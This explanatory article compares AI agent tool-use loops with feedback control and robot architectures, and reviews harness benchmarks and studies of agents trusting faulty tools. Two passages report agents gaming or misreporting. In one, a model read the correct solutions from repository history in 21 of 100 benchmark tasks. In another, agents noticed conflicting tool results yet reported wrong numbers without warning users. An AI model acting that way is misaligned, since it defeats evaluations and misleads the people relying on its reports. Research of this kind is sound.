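# Sense-reason-act loops in AI agents, compared with state estimation, planning and control

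## What is a sense-reason-act loop, and where does the idea come from?

A sense-reason-act loop is a cycle in which a system takes in information about its surroundings, works out what to do, does it, and then takes in new information that partly reflects what it just did. Thermostats, autopilots and mobile robots all run these loops. So do AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them repeatedly call tools (run a command, query a database, open a web page) in pursuit of a goal.

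Inventors built such loops long before anyone had a theory of them. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes an egg incubator that Cornelis Drebbel designed in about 1620. As the water around the eggs warmed, alcohol in a glass vessel expanded and pushed up a float, which lowered a damper on the furnace. Around 1788, James Watt adapted a spinning-ball governor to keep his steam engines at a steady speed. James Clerk Maxwell apparently made the first systematic study of when such devices settle down, in 1868. Roboticists took up the loop a century later and divided it into the parts that people now use to describe AI agents.

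### The basic terms

A house with a furnace and a thermostat contains every piece of the loop. The *state* is the set of facts about the house, mainly how warm the rooms are, that determine what happens next, given what the furnace and the weather do. An *observation* is what the thermostat receives about the state, in this case a temperature reading from one spot on a wall. The two possible *actions* are furnace on and furnace off. The *goal*, which control engineers call the reference or setpoint, is the temperature someone has set, and the *error* is the reference minus the reading. The *controller* turns the error into an action.

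Engineers call the thing being controlled the *plant*, which here is the house and its furnace. The matching word for an AI agent is *environment*, which means everything outside the agent that its tool calls can read or change. A *disturbance* is an influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as heat leaking through the walls or a door that someone leaves open.

In the Pearson chapter's example, it is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the setpoint rises from 55°F to 65°F. The error is large, so the furnace runs until the room is slightly above 65°F and then shuts off. The house cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace starts again, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the day. The thermostat does this without any information about the outdoor temperature or the insulation.

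An agent's observation can differ from the actual state, and this often causes problems. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against the wall behind the thermostat, and now his study gets cold whenever dinner is baking. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which kept the reading low while the batch overheated.

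### Open loop and closed loop

A system runs in *open loop* when it follows a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and in *closed loop* when it chooses each action based on new observations. Cruise control in a car shows how much the difference can matter.

Suppose each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. Then y = 10(u − 0.5w), where y is the speed, u is the throttle angle and w is the grade. An open-loop controller ignores the speedometer. To reach a reference speed r, it sets u = r/10, which gives y = r − 5w. With r = 65 mph, the car goes 65 mph on a flat road and 60 mph up a 1% grade.

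A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle in proportion to the error, say u = 10(r − y). Substituting this into the equation for the car and solving for y gives

y = (100/101) r − (5/101) w.

The same hill now slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. The drawback is a small permanent error, since the car does about 64.4 mph on the flat, but a driver can correct this by setting the reference slightly high. Feedback also reduces the effect of an inaccurate model of the car. If a degree of throttle actually adds 9 mph, the open-loop car does 58.5 mph on the flat, while the closed-loop car still does 64.3 mph.

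The number 101 is one plus the *loop gain*, which is the plant's gain (10) times the controller's gain (10). The Stanford University lecture slides *Feedback control systems* derive the same rule for a heater, where closing the loop divides the error by one plus the loop gain. With a loop gain of 10, a 5°F drop in the surrounding temperature lowers the heated object's temperature by only 0.45°F.

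Feedback also has drawbacks that limit how far the gain should be turned up. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, feedback feeds the sensor's noise into the plant and can make a stable system unstable. This instability is what makes a public-address system squeal. The microphone picks up the loudspeakers, the amplifier boosts the sound, and it goes round again, louder each time. The astronomer George Airy ran into the same problem in 1840 with a governor meant to turn his telescope steadily, and wrote that the machine "became perfectly wild".

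### Sense, plan, act

A thermostat doesn't need a plan because it has only two actions, and the sign of the temperature error determines which one to take. A robot that must push a box in another room has a harder problem, because the order of its actions matters and the first useful action may not bring it any closer to the box.

In the mid-1980s, the dominant view in AI was that a mobile robot's software should have three parts: a sensing system that turns raw sonar or camera data into a description of the world, a planner that uses this description and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system that carries out the plan. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a 1998 book chapter written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits this scheme to Nils Nilsson in 1980. Information flows one way, from sensors to motors. Researchers put nearly all their effort into planning and building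 the description because they considered execution easy, since it resembles running a computer program.

The best-known robot in this tradition is Shakey, which the research institute SRI built between 1966 and 1972. It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and a room-sized computer steered it by radio. According to Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, Shakey's description of the world at the start of one set of experiments held 170 logical statements about where each box was, which doors were clear and which rooms had known contents. To make the surroundings easy to describe, the team painted the boxes and wedges in uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows.

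If an operator typed an instruction to block a certain door with a certain box, Shakey's planner, STRIPS, could produce a sequence of five actions: go to a door, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place. STRIPS represented each action by the conditions it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and assumed that everything else stays the same. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson noted that this left out simultaneous actions, the time actions take, and any changes in the world not caused by the plan.

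Gat calls the execution of such plans open-loop, which describes the general scheme better than it describes Shakey, because Shakey had a program to check its progress. John Munson, a member of the team, had argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings has to monitor whether its plan is working. For every point in the plan, Shakey's monitor had a list of the conditions that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. After each action, it checked whether the goal was already met. If not, it checked the conditions for the last step, then those for the last two steps, and so on backwards, and resumed the plan at the latest point whose conditions held. It could therefore skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that had failed. If no point fitted, it called STRIPS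 for a new plan.

Shakey closed the loop between one action and the next, but Fikes and Nilsson say that its monitor accepted the sensor feedback as correct. It did not allow for sensor errors that could make a condition look false, and it did not collect more data to resolve uncertainty.

Gat describes two difficulties the scheme ran into outside a prepared room. Planning takes time, and the world can change in the meantime so that the finished plan no longer applies. And if one step has an unexpected result, the later steps run in a situation they were not meant for. Roboticists called the second difficulty "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button. Both difficulties arise because a description of the world and a half-finished plan rely on stored assumptions that go out of date.

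The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Hierarchical Control*, also questions whether the sensing stage can produce one description of the world that suits every use. For example, a robot avoiding a table leg and a robot looking for a cup need different information from the same camera image.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a different way to divide up the problem of robot control. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the usual design as a chain of sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. Brooks accepted that the chain closes a feedback loop through the environment, but he objected that the robot cannot run at all until every link exists, and that changing one link tends to force changes in its neighbours.

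Brooks's alternative, which he called a *subsumption architecture*, was a stack of behaviours, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 sends it towards places it can see in the distance. Higher levels, up to level 7, would build maps, notice changes, make plans and reason about how objects behave. A higher level suppresses signals inside a lower one and substitutes its own. The lower level keeps running, so if the higher one is too slow to produce anything, the robot still does something sensible.

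Level 0 shows how little machinery a behaviour may need. The software treated every obstacle detected by the robot's twelve sonars as a force pushing the robot away, stronger at close range, and added the forces up. If the total was large enough, the robot moved off in that direction, and if something appeared directly ahead, it stopped. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. The robot could also recover from some mistakes without representing them. When faulty sonar readings gave it a destination behind a wall, it stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall cancelled out. Another module detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new destination.

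Brooks had little evidence for so large a claim. He reported a few hours of robots wandering in a laboratory and a machine room. Levels 0 and 1 worked, level 2 was partly built, and the planning levels did not exist yet. Still, the robots were fast and coped with moving people, a problem most earlier projects had put off.

The approach later reached the limit of what it could do. Its high point, in Gat's account, was Herbert, a robot that looked for soda cans in offices. There is no record of Herbert completing a retrieval without a fault. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the architecture in 1991, found that because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, even a small change to a lower layer could require redesigning the whole controller.

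Gat also points out that a robot without memory can be misled by its current sensor readings. A sonar pulse that strikes a smooth wall at an angle bounces away and never returns, so the robot doesn't detect the wall. A robot that remembers detecting the wall a moment ago can still avoid it. Brooks's followers liked to say that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot should look at the world instead of storing a description that may go out of date. Both approaches could still leave a robot with wrong information, either because its stored description was out of date or because its current readings were wrong.

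### Three layers

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a similar compromise. It has three components that run at the same time, which Gat distinguishes by what each one stores.

- The *controller* stores almost nothing. It runs simple feedback loops, such as following a wall, and must finish each cycle within a fixed short time. It need not always succeed, but it should always detect when it has failed, so that another component can step in.
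- The *sequencer* stores memories of the past. It decides which of the controller's behaviours should be running, watches how they turn out and responds to surprises. It does no searching through possible futures.
- The *deliberator* stores predictions about the future. It does the slow work, mostly planning, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before an answer comes back.

"Slow" here means slow compared with the rate at which the environment changes. Gat notes that if the environment changed slowly enough, or the planner were fast enough, the planner could run inside the controller, and the result would be much the same as the old sense-plan-act design. On this view, the old design was wrong only for robots in realistic surroundings with the planners of the day. Gat also acknowledges that the three layers are based on experience of what had worked, and that no theory requires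 them.

The builders differed over which layer should be in charge. In the version called 3T, it is the planner. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, gives the example of a repair robot on a space station. The planner lists the day's tasks, and the sequencer turns "attach to the site" into a routine that depends on the circumstances, using the magnet if the hull is ferrous and the gripper if it is not. The sequencer handles routine work well but cannot assess a task's wider consequences, so the planner does that. In Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge. When it cannot proceed, it can slow the robot down and call the planner while still checking for anything more urgent, as Bryson (2005) explains in *Reactive Plans and Three-Layer Architectures*.

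Many tasks did not need the planner. Bonasso and colleagues report that, using only the lower two layers, a robot called Chip ran for hours without difficulty and picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials.

Alfred, a small cylindrical robot, used all three components in a 1993 contest to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but didn't know where on the map it was starting. The controller followed walls while the sequencer recorded the robot's turns. The deliberator compared that record with the map until only one position fitted, then planned a route. It did both by exhaustive search, which was practical because the maze was small. Alfred could not detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when it was near one. Even so, it was the only robot to finish the event, and one person had written the contest code in three days.

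Other fields divide the loop into different stages. The military strategist John Boyd's diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* showed it as observe, orient, decide and act. Orientation draws on culture, heritage and previous experience, and can guide action without a separate decision. Designers of self-managing software divide the loop into monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with all four stages sharing one store of knowledge, as in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005).

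### Estimator, planner, controller

The three layers divide a robot's software by speed, whereas control theory divides it by function. Only control theory's division has a mathematical theory for each part.

An *estimator* turns observations into an estimate of the state, usually by combining each new reading with a prediction. The general method for this is the Bayes filter. A *planner* takes the estimate and the goal and chooses a course of action. A *controller*, in this narrower sense, compares the estimated state with that course and corrects deviations.

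Alfred did all three jobs, but they did not correspond one-to-one to its layers. The deliberator planned the route, the controller steered along the wall, and both did some estimation. The deliberator worked out where the robot was from the turns it had made, while a few lines of code in the control layer estimated the distance to the wall. That code rejected any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance. Without this filter, a single lost echo would make the wall seem far away, the robot would turn towards it, and the next readings would be worse. If Alfred travelled two metres without an acceptable reading, it stopped.

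### An example: restoring a web service

Suppose an AI agent has to restore a web service that has gone down. Either the disk is full or the database has crashed, and the agent cannot see which. It can run a diagnostic, which names the right cause 85% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, but it loses 1 point for doing so. It can carry out either repair. The right repair earns 10 points, while the wrong one does damage and loses 100. The agent can also hand the problem to a human, which scores 0.

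| Action | If the disk is full | If the database has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the diagnostic | −1; names the disk 85% of the time | −1; names the database 85% of the time |
| Clear the disk | +10 | −100 |
| Repair the database | −100 | +10 |
| Hand over to a human | 0 | 0 |

The terms from the thermostat also apply here. The goal is a working service, the state is whichever fault is present, and the diagnostic's output is an observation. A thermostat's error determines its action, because a room that is too cold needs heat. But here the error is that the service is down, which looks the same under both faults, so the agent has to estimate which fault is present. It also has to choose between testing, repairing and handing over, and if it attempts a repair, check whether the service has come back.

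## How does an AI agent carry out one turn of the loop?

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives agent = model + harness as the most popular definition of an AI agent.

The *model* is the language model alone. It takes in text and produces a probability distribution over possible continuations. It cannot run a command or open a file. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what text the model receives, which tools are available, how results come back, how the agent recovers from failures and when it stops.

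### One turn, step by step

The loop below is a simplified version of the one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), with a validity check added.

```
history = [task]
repeat up to the step limit:
    context = build_context(instructions, tool_list, history)
    text    = model(context)
    call    = parse(text)
    if there is no call:   return text
    if the call is valid:  result = run(call)
    otherwise:             result = an error message
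    history = history + [text, result]
```

In the web-service example, the history at first holds only the task, which is to restore the service. The harness combines this history with its standing instructions and a description of four tools, one for each action the agent can take. The result is the *context*, the text that the model receives on this turn.

The model then generates text. It might write that two faults would explain the symptoms, and end with a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format such as `{"name": "run_diagnostic", "server": "web-01"}`. The parser finds the call in the text. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the agent has permission to use it on that server, then runs it. The diagnostic returns "disk full", and the harness adds the model's text and this result to the history. The model stores nothing between calls, so the harness must include both in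 the context for the next turn.

The model interacts with the server only through text. If it misspells the tool's name, the server doesn't change and the loop adds an error message to the history. If it writes that it has run the diagnostic and fixed the disk but includes no tool call, this loop treats the text as the final answer and stops while the service is still down. The loop also stops if it reaches the step limit. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the harness also checks after each result whether the context is long enough to need compressing.

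### The loop as a policy

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what has happened so far. The loop above is a policy, and writing it as one shows what the model and the harness each contribute.

Let h be the history and c(h) the context that the harness builds from it. The model assigns a probability p(y | c(h)) to every possible text y. Many different texts lead to the same action, since the wording around a tool call makes no difference to what the tool does. The probability that the agent takes action a is therefore

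π(a | h) = Σ p(y | c(h)), summed over all texts y that the harness turns into action a.

Training determines p, while the harness determines c and which texts count as which action. Changing the harness can therefore change the agent's policy even if the model stays the same. Suppose that on the first turn the model outputs a call to run the diagnostic with probability 70%, a call to clear the disk with probability 20%, and a garbled call with probability 10%. If the harness prompts the model again after a garbled call, and the probabilities stay the same, the agent runs the diagnostic 78% of the time and clears the disk 22% of the time. If the harness also rejects any repair before a diagnostic has run, and prompts the model again, the agent always starts with the diagnostic.

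### Where the pattern comes from

The best-known early version of this loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning but could not look anything up, while other systems produced actions with no written reasoning. ReAct interleaved reasoning and acting by adding "thoughts" to the agent's possible actions. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context and can influence later steps.

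The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without further training. The team gave it a few worked examples written by people and, for comparison, the same examples with the thoughts deleted. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of 134 games, and the best without them in 45%. In a simulated online shop, the success rates were 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. On two sets of factual questions that the agent could research on Wikipedia, including thoughts improved scores by only about two points (27.4 against 25.7, and 60.9 against 58.9).

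Some kinds of thought helped more than others. When the team limited the thoughts to comments on the current situation and what remained to be done, the ALFWorld score fell to 53%. Agents limited in this way were bad at breaking a goal into steps and at guessing where an object was likely to be.

On the first set of questions, chain-of-thought reasoning without any tools scored 29.4, slightly better than ReAct. In a hand-labelled sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

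*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaving reasoning with actions was what helped. It attributes ReAct's performance on ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks, and reports that even using synonyms in the examples affected the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but not to the practice of acting, reading the result and choosing again.

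Current agents have kept that practice and mostly dropped the worked examples. Developers now train models to reason before they act and to produce tool calls in a fixed format. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe this as a move from ReAct-style loops to models with built-in reasoning, some of which let developers set how much the model reasons. An experiment in the ReAct paper had already suggested that training would help. Smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three alternatives, but after training on 3,000 successful runs they did best with ReAct. The name is still used for a simple loop. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses "ReAct" in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) to mean a simple harness in which the agent acts, gets the result and repeats.

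### Matching the parts

Several surveys describe this loop in terms taken from control. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) model it in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions in which actions change the state with certain probabilities and the agent observes the state only partially. The agent forms a plan from its goal and its belief about the state, turns the plan into an action, receives an observation, stores it in memory and updates the belief. Arunkumar and colleagues use a similar cycle of perception, memory update, planning and action.

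This notation gives each stage its own function. In most agents, however, a single model call interprets the last result, revises the plan and picks the next action, and no line of code computes a belief. The pairings below are therefore only candidates.

| Control engineering | Candidate in an AI agent | Web-service example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The environment | The server, its disk and its database |
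| Reference | The task text | "Restore the service" |
| Sensor | Tools that return information, and harness code that trims or reformats it | The diagnostic |
| Estimator | The harness's context builder, and the model's interpretation of the context | Working out which fault is present |
| Planner | The model's written reasoning, or a to-do list | Diagnose, repair, check |
| Controller | Disputed | Choosing whether to test, repair or hand over |
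| Actuator | The harness code that runs tool calls | The process that deletes files or restarts the database |
| Execution monitor | The harness's checks, retries and limits | Rejecting a call to a tool that does not exist |

### Which part is the controller?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the model is an "open-loop" policy. It has no memory beyond its context and can correct its mistakes only through feedback from the harness. They conclude that recovering from errors and staying on course over a long task are properties of the harness, which they call the controller. By "state" they mean the agent's context and stored memory, not the condition of the server. On this account, the harness regulates both the model and what is in its context.

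Some researchers have built harnesses that fit this description closely. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026), a small learning program outside the model chooses among 729 ways of assembling the context, which differ in things like prompt style, memory and the amount of checking, and learns from the results. Performance drifted slightly downwards in three of four test runs of 60 tasks each. Paul attributes this to having far too few tasks to learn about 729 options. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a policy on records of earlier runs to select a harness operation at each step.

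Another answer is that the controller is the whole agent, or the model within it. Arunkumar and colleagues call the model a "cognitive controller". Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse agents that can change the control system they belong to while it runs. In the most literal case, from *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a language model receives a goal, uses past data or a prediction tool, and outputs actuator commands with a short rationale.

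Engineers who work with physical plants often prefer a third arrangement, in which the language model supervises an ordinary controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, write the controller as u = κ(x; θ), where x is the state, u is the command and θ is a set of parameters such as targets and limits. The controller computes u every few milliseconds, and the language model resets θ every few seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the old θ. This is much like the three-layer robots, with the language model as the deliberator. A web service could work this way, with an agent setting the minimum and maximum number of servers while a conventional program adds and removes them as traffic changes.

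This arrangement keeps the language model out of the inner loop, where it would be too slow and unpredictable. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) gives a model this supervisory role in a simulated chemical process that is unstable without control. The paper notes that putting a model directly into a fast loop offers no guarantee of stability. It also cites a test by Rosenthal (2026) in which a language model supervised conventional controllers on a distillation column. The model helped the column reach unusual targets, but the combination was worse at rejecting disturbances than model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly optimises over a short forecast.

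### How much the harness matters

Zhang and colleagues support their answer with benchmark results for the same model in different harnesses. Their leading example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that an agent passes if its code makes the new tests succeed without breaking the old ones. The model scored 45.9% in the standard harness of Scale, the company behind the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

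The first figure comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard and has a margin of error of 3.6 points. The second is less certain because Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Augment Code, which makes a competing agent, reports in *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* that the same model scored 49.75% in Claude Code and 51.80% in its own product. If 49.75% is right, the gap between Scale's harness and Claude Code is about 4 points rather than 9.5, which is close to the margin of error.

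Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model twice in each of three harnesses, using the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history and raw error messages. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to roll back to an earlier point.

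| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses averaged 7.8 times the variance between models. Each harness had a different best model.

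This is good evidence that a harness can make a large difference, but the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the team's choice to compare similar models using harnesses designed to differ. The team acknowledges that the ratio is not universal and limits its thesis to models of comparable ability. Models range from 1.5% to 61.5% across Scale's full leaderboard, where conditions are similar though not identical. The changes in ranking are also fragile, because three of the six reversals between pairs of models reported in the paper depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

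Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50% reliability. It compared Claude Code with the plain ReAct loop, using Opus 4.5 in both. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. OpenAI's Codex harness, running GPT-5, beat METR's own more elaborate harness in 14.5% of samples. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests have no user.

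*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of these differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. According to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a software vendor's guide to the benchmark, a team at the research institute imec got a similar result with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, which solved 32 or 33 of 64 tasks in each of three harnesses, at a computing cost of $22.80 in one and $45 in each of the others.

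The choice of harness tends to have the largest effect when one of the options suits the task badly. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in a harness made for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, switching Opus 4.5 to a harness based on Claude Code raised its score so much that the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved, although corrections to the grading also contributed. When both harnesses suit the task well, the choice seems to affect cost more reliably than success.

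### Does that make the harness the controller?

Every part of a feedback loop can affect the result, so even a large effect on the score would not show that the harness is the controller. In the cruise control example from the previous section, the car does 64.4 mph on the flat with a reference of 65 mph. If the controller's gain falls by 10%, the speed drops by less than 0.1 mph. If instead the speedometer starts to read 10% low, the car speeds up to 71.4 mph. Someone who tried to find the controller by swapping parts and measuring the change in speed would wrongly pick the speedometer.

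A harness can raise an agent's score by changing what the agent can observe, which is the role of a sensor rather than a controller. Morph reports that the test environments in SWE-bench Pro contained each project's full version history, including the correct solution. One harness hid this history from the model's file listings, but another, mini-swe-agent, did not. A user of mini-swe-agent found that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the answer in 21 of 100 tasks.

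A controller is closed-loop if each new command depends on a new measurement. A model meets this condition when it receives the result of its last tool call before choosing the next one. Zhang and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that the model is open-loop, because it has no memory and receives only what the harness passes on. But the cruise controller u = 10(r − y) is closed-loop, although it has no memory and receives only the speedometer reading. Even the minimal harness, which the paper calls an open-loop baseline, returned tool results to the model, and agents using it solved more than half the tasks.

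The paper also claims that an agent's response to errors is a property of the harness and does not improve with a better model, but its own data suggest otherwise. Switching from the improved harness to the full one, which mainly added error detection and recovery, raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points, GPT-5.4's by 5 and Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5. Most of these gaps are small for 100 tasks, but they fit the simpler view that the harness reports an error and the model has to respond usefully.

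The rival answers are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each treats as the plant. If the plant is the model and its context, as in Paul's experiment, the harness is the controller. If the plant is a chemical process with its own regulators, the agent is a supervisor. For an agent repairing a web service, the plant is the server, and the controller is the policy π, which belongs to the model and the harness together. The model makes most of the choices that depend on the server's condition, such as whether to clear the disk or repair the database. The harness makes a few, such as whether to retry a command that timed out or block a repair that nobody has approved.

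## What can an agent learn through its tools, and when is that information wrong?

An agent repairing a web service learns about the disk and the database only from the text its tools return, so the tools do the job that sensors do in a control system.

### Tool returns as measurements

Control engineers often write a measurement as y = h(x) + v, where x is the state, h is a known function and v is random noise. For a thermostat, x includes the temperature of every room, and h gives the temperature at one spot on a wall. The manufacturer can estimate the typical size of v by comparing the thermometer with a better one. Readings also arrive at a fixed rate. If each has an independent error of about 0.5°F, the average of four has an error of about 0.25°F.

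An agent has to request most of its observations by calling tools. It chooses the tool and the query, but the tool's designer has already decided the format of the answer and how much of it to return. Usually nobody has measured how often the answer is wrong. Repeating the call may not help. For example, a tool that cuts off a table after 100 rows will cut it off in the same place next time, so the agent gets no new information.

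*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a noisy return as õ = π_noise(o), where o is the tool's original return and π_noise is a language model that alters it. The model may replace the return with an error, cut it short, insert wrong information or add irrelevant detail. This description is much looser than h(x) + v, since it gives no typical size for the error and doesn't imply that errors cancel out over many calls.

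An example from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) shows how much the length and format of a tool's output can matter. An agent had to add up revenue figures, but the tool returned only half the rows and no error message. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", the correct sum of the rows it had, but the right answer was $48,750. The output looked like a complete table, so the agent could not have detected the missing rows by studying it more carefully. A line such as "rows 1–20 of 40" would have made the gap visible. A tool that returned only the total would have given the right answer in a few characters, but the agent could not have used it to work out which row was the largest.

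An agent can also get accurate information about the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call after the model had written the call, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather query. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where every call ran without an error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

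### When a tool returns a wrong answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how readily agents accept wrong results from tools. They tested 14 models with three tools and changed only the part of each result that was relevant to the answer.

- *Web search.* The agents answered 418 factual questions, using their own search terms and getting up to five results per search. A language model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer. In the main condition this was a plausible one, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor. Other conditions used an unrelated answer (the number 11) or an invented one ("Teslan Fengrave").
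- *Sub-agent.* The agents asked a second language model to summarise papers and novels. They got back five sentences without the source text, so they could not check the summary against the document. In the main condition, one headline claim was false.
- *Code executor.* The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The team multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, which was between 1.01 and 2 in the main condition, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

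The *adoption rate* is how often the agent, after receiving the wrong content, used it in its final answer. The *override rate* is the same rate, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Main condition, average of 14 models (%) | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
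| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents resisted crude errors better but still accepted many of them. They adopted 12.6% of unrelated search answers, 36.9% of invented ones, and 24.5% of arithmetic results that were off by a factor of more than two.

A high adoption rate does not by itself show a fault in an agent. Agents search the web because the model may lack the answer or have learned one that is now out of date, and an agent that rejected every surprising result would gain nothing from searching. The override rate largely answers this objection because it leaves out the questions on which the agent needed help. In the search test, agents abandoned a correct answer more than half the time.

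The objection is still partly right. A model that gives the right answer two times out of three may still be unsure of it, and the weight a new reading deserves depends on how reliable both the reading and the earlier belief are. The search test also gave the agents little reason for doubt, because the rewriting removed the right answer from all the results and every source that addressed the question agreed on the wrong one. Searching again returned more sources with the same wrong answer, so a careful person might have accepted it too.

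The errors in the arithmetic runs are harder to excuse. Two Qwen models that write out their reasoning noted a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they went on to adopt a wrong number. In 73% and 64% of these runs, they had also written down the right number. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained adopted errors warned the user. The figure was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned users unusually often. However much an agent should trust its tools, it should not report a wrong number without mentioning a conflict it noticed.

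In arithmetic, the source of a wrong output also seemed to affect whether models adopted it. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong outputs from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the same outputs were presented as information from the user. For search, the two rates were similar (75.4% and 77.4%). The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the agent had access to the tool, so the stated source may not fully explain the difference in arithmetic.

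The problem persisted in more realistic tasks. When a sub-agent's report on a long document contained one decisive sentence that was false, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. In tasks that required looking up a fact and using it in a calculation, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tool returns were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The team ran each question only once with the tool and once without, so the margins of error are wide. For Claude Sonnet 5, the override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

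None of the remedies came close to solving the problem. The best overall was telling the model to check conflicting returns with further tool calls, which lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. This instruction might work better outside the experiment, where a second search can turn up a source that disagrees. Telling the model to compare returns with its own knowledge lowered adoption in search further, to 67.6%, but reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Labelling search results as low-reliability lowered adoption to 70.3%.

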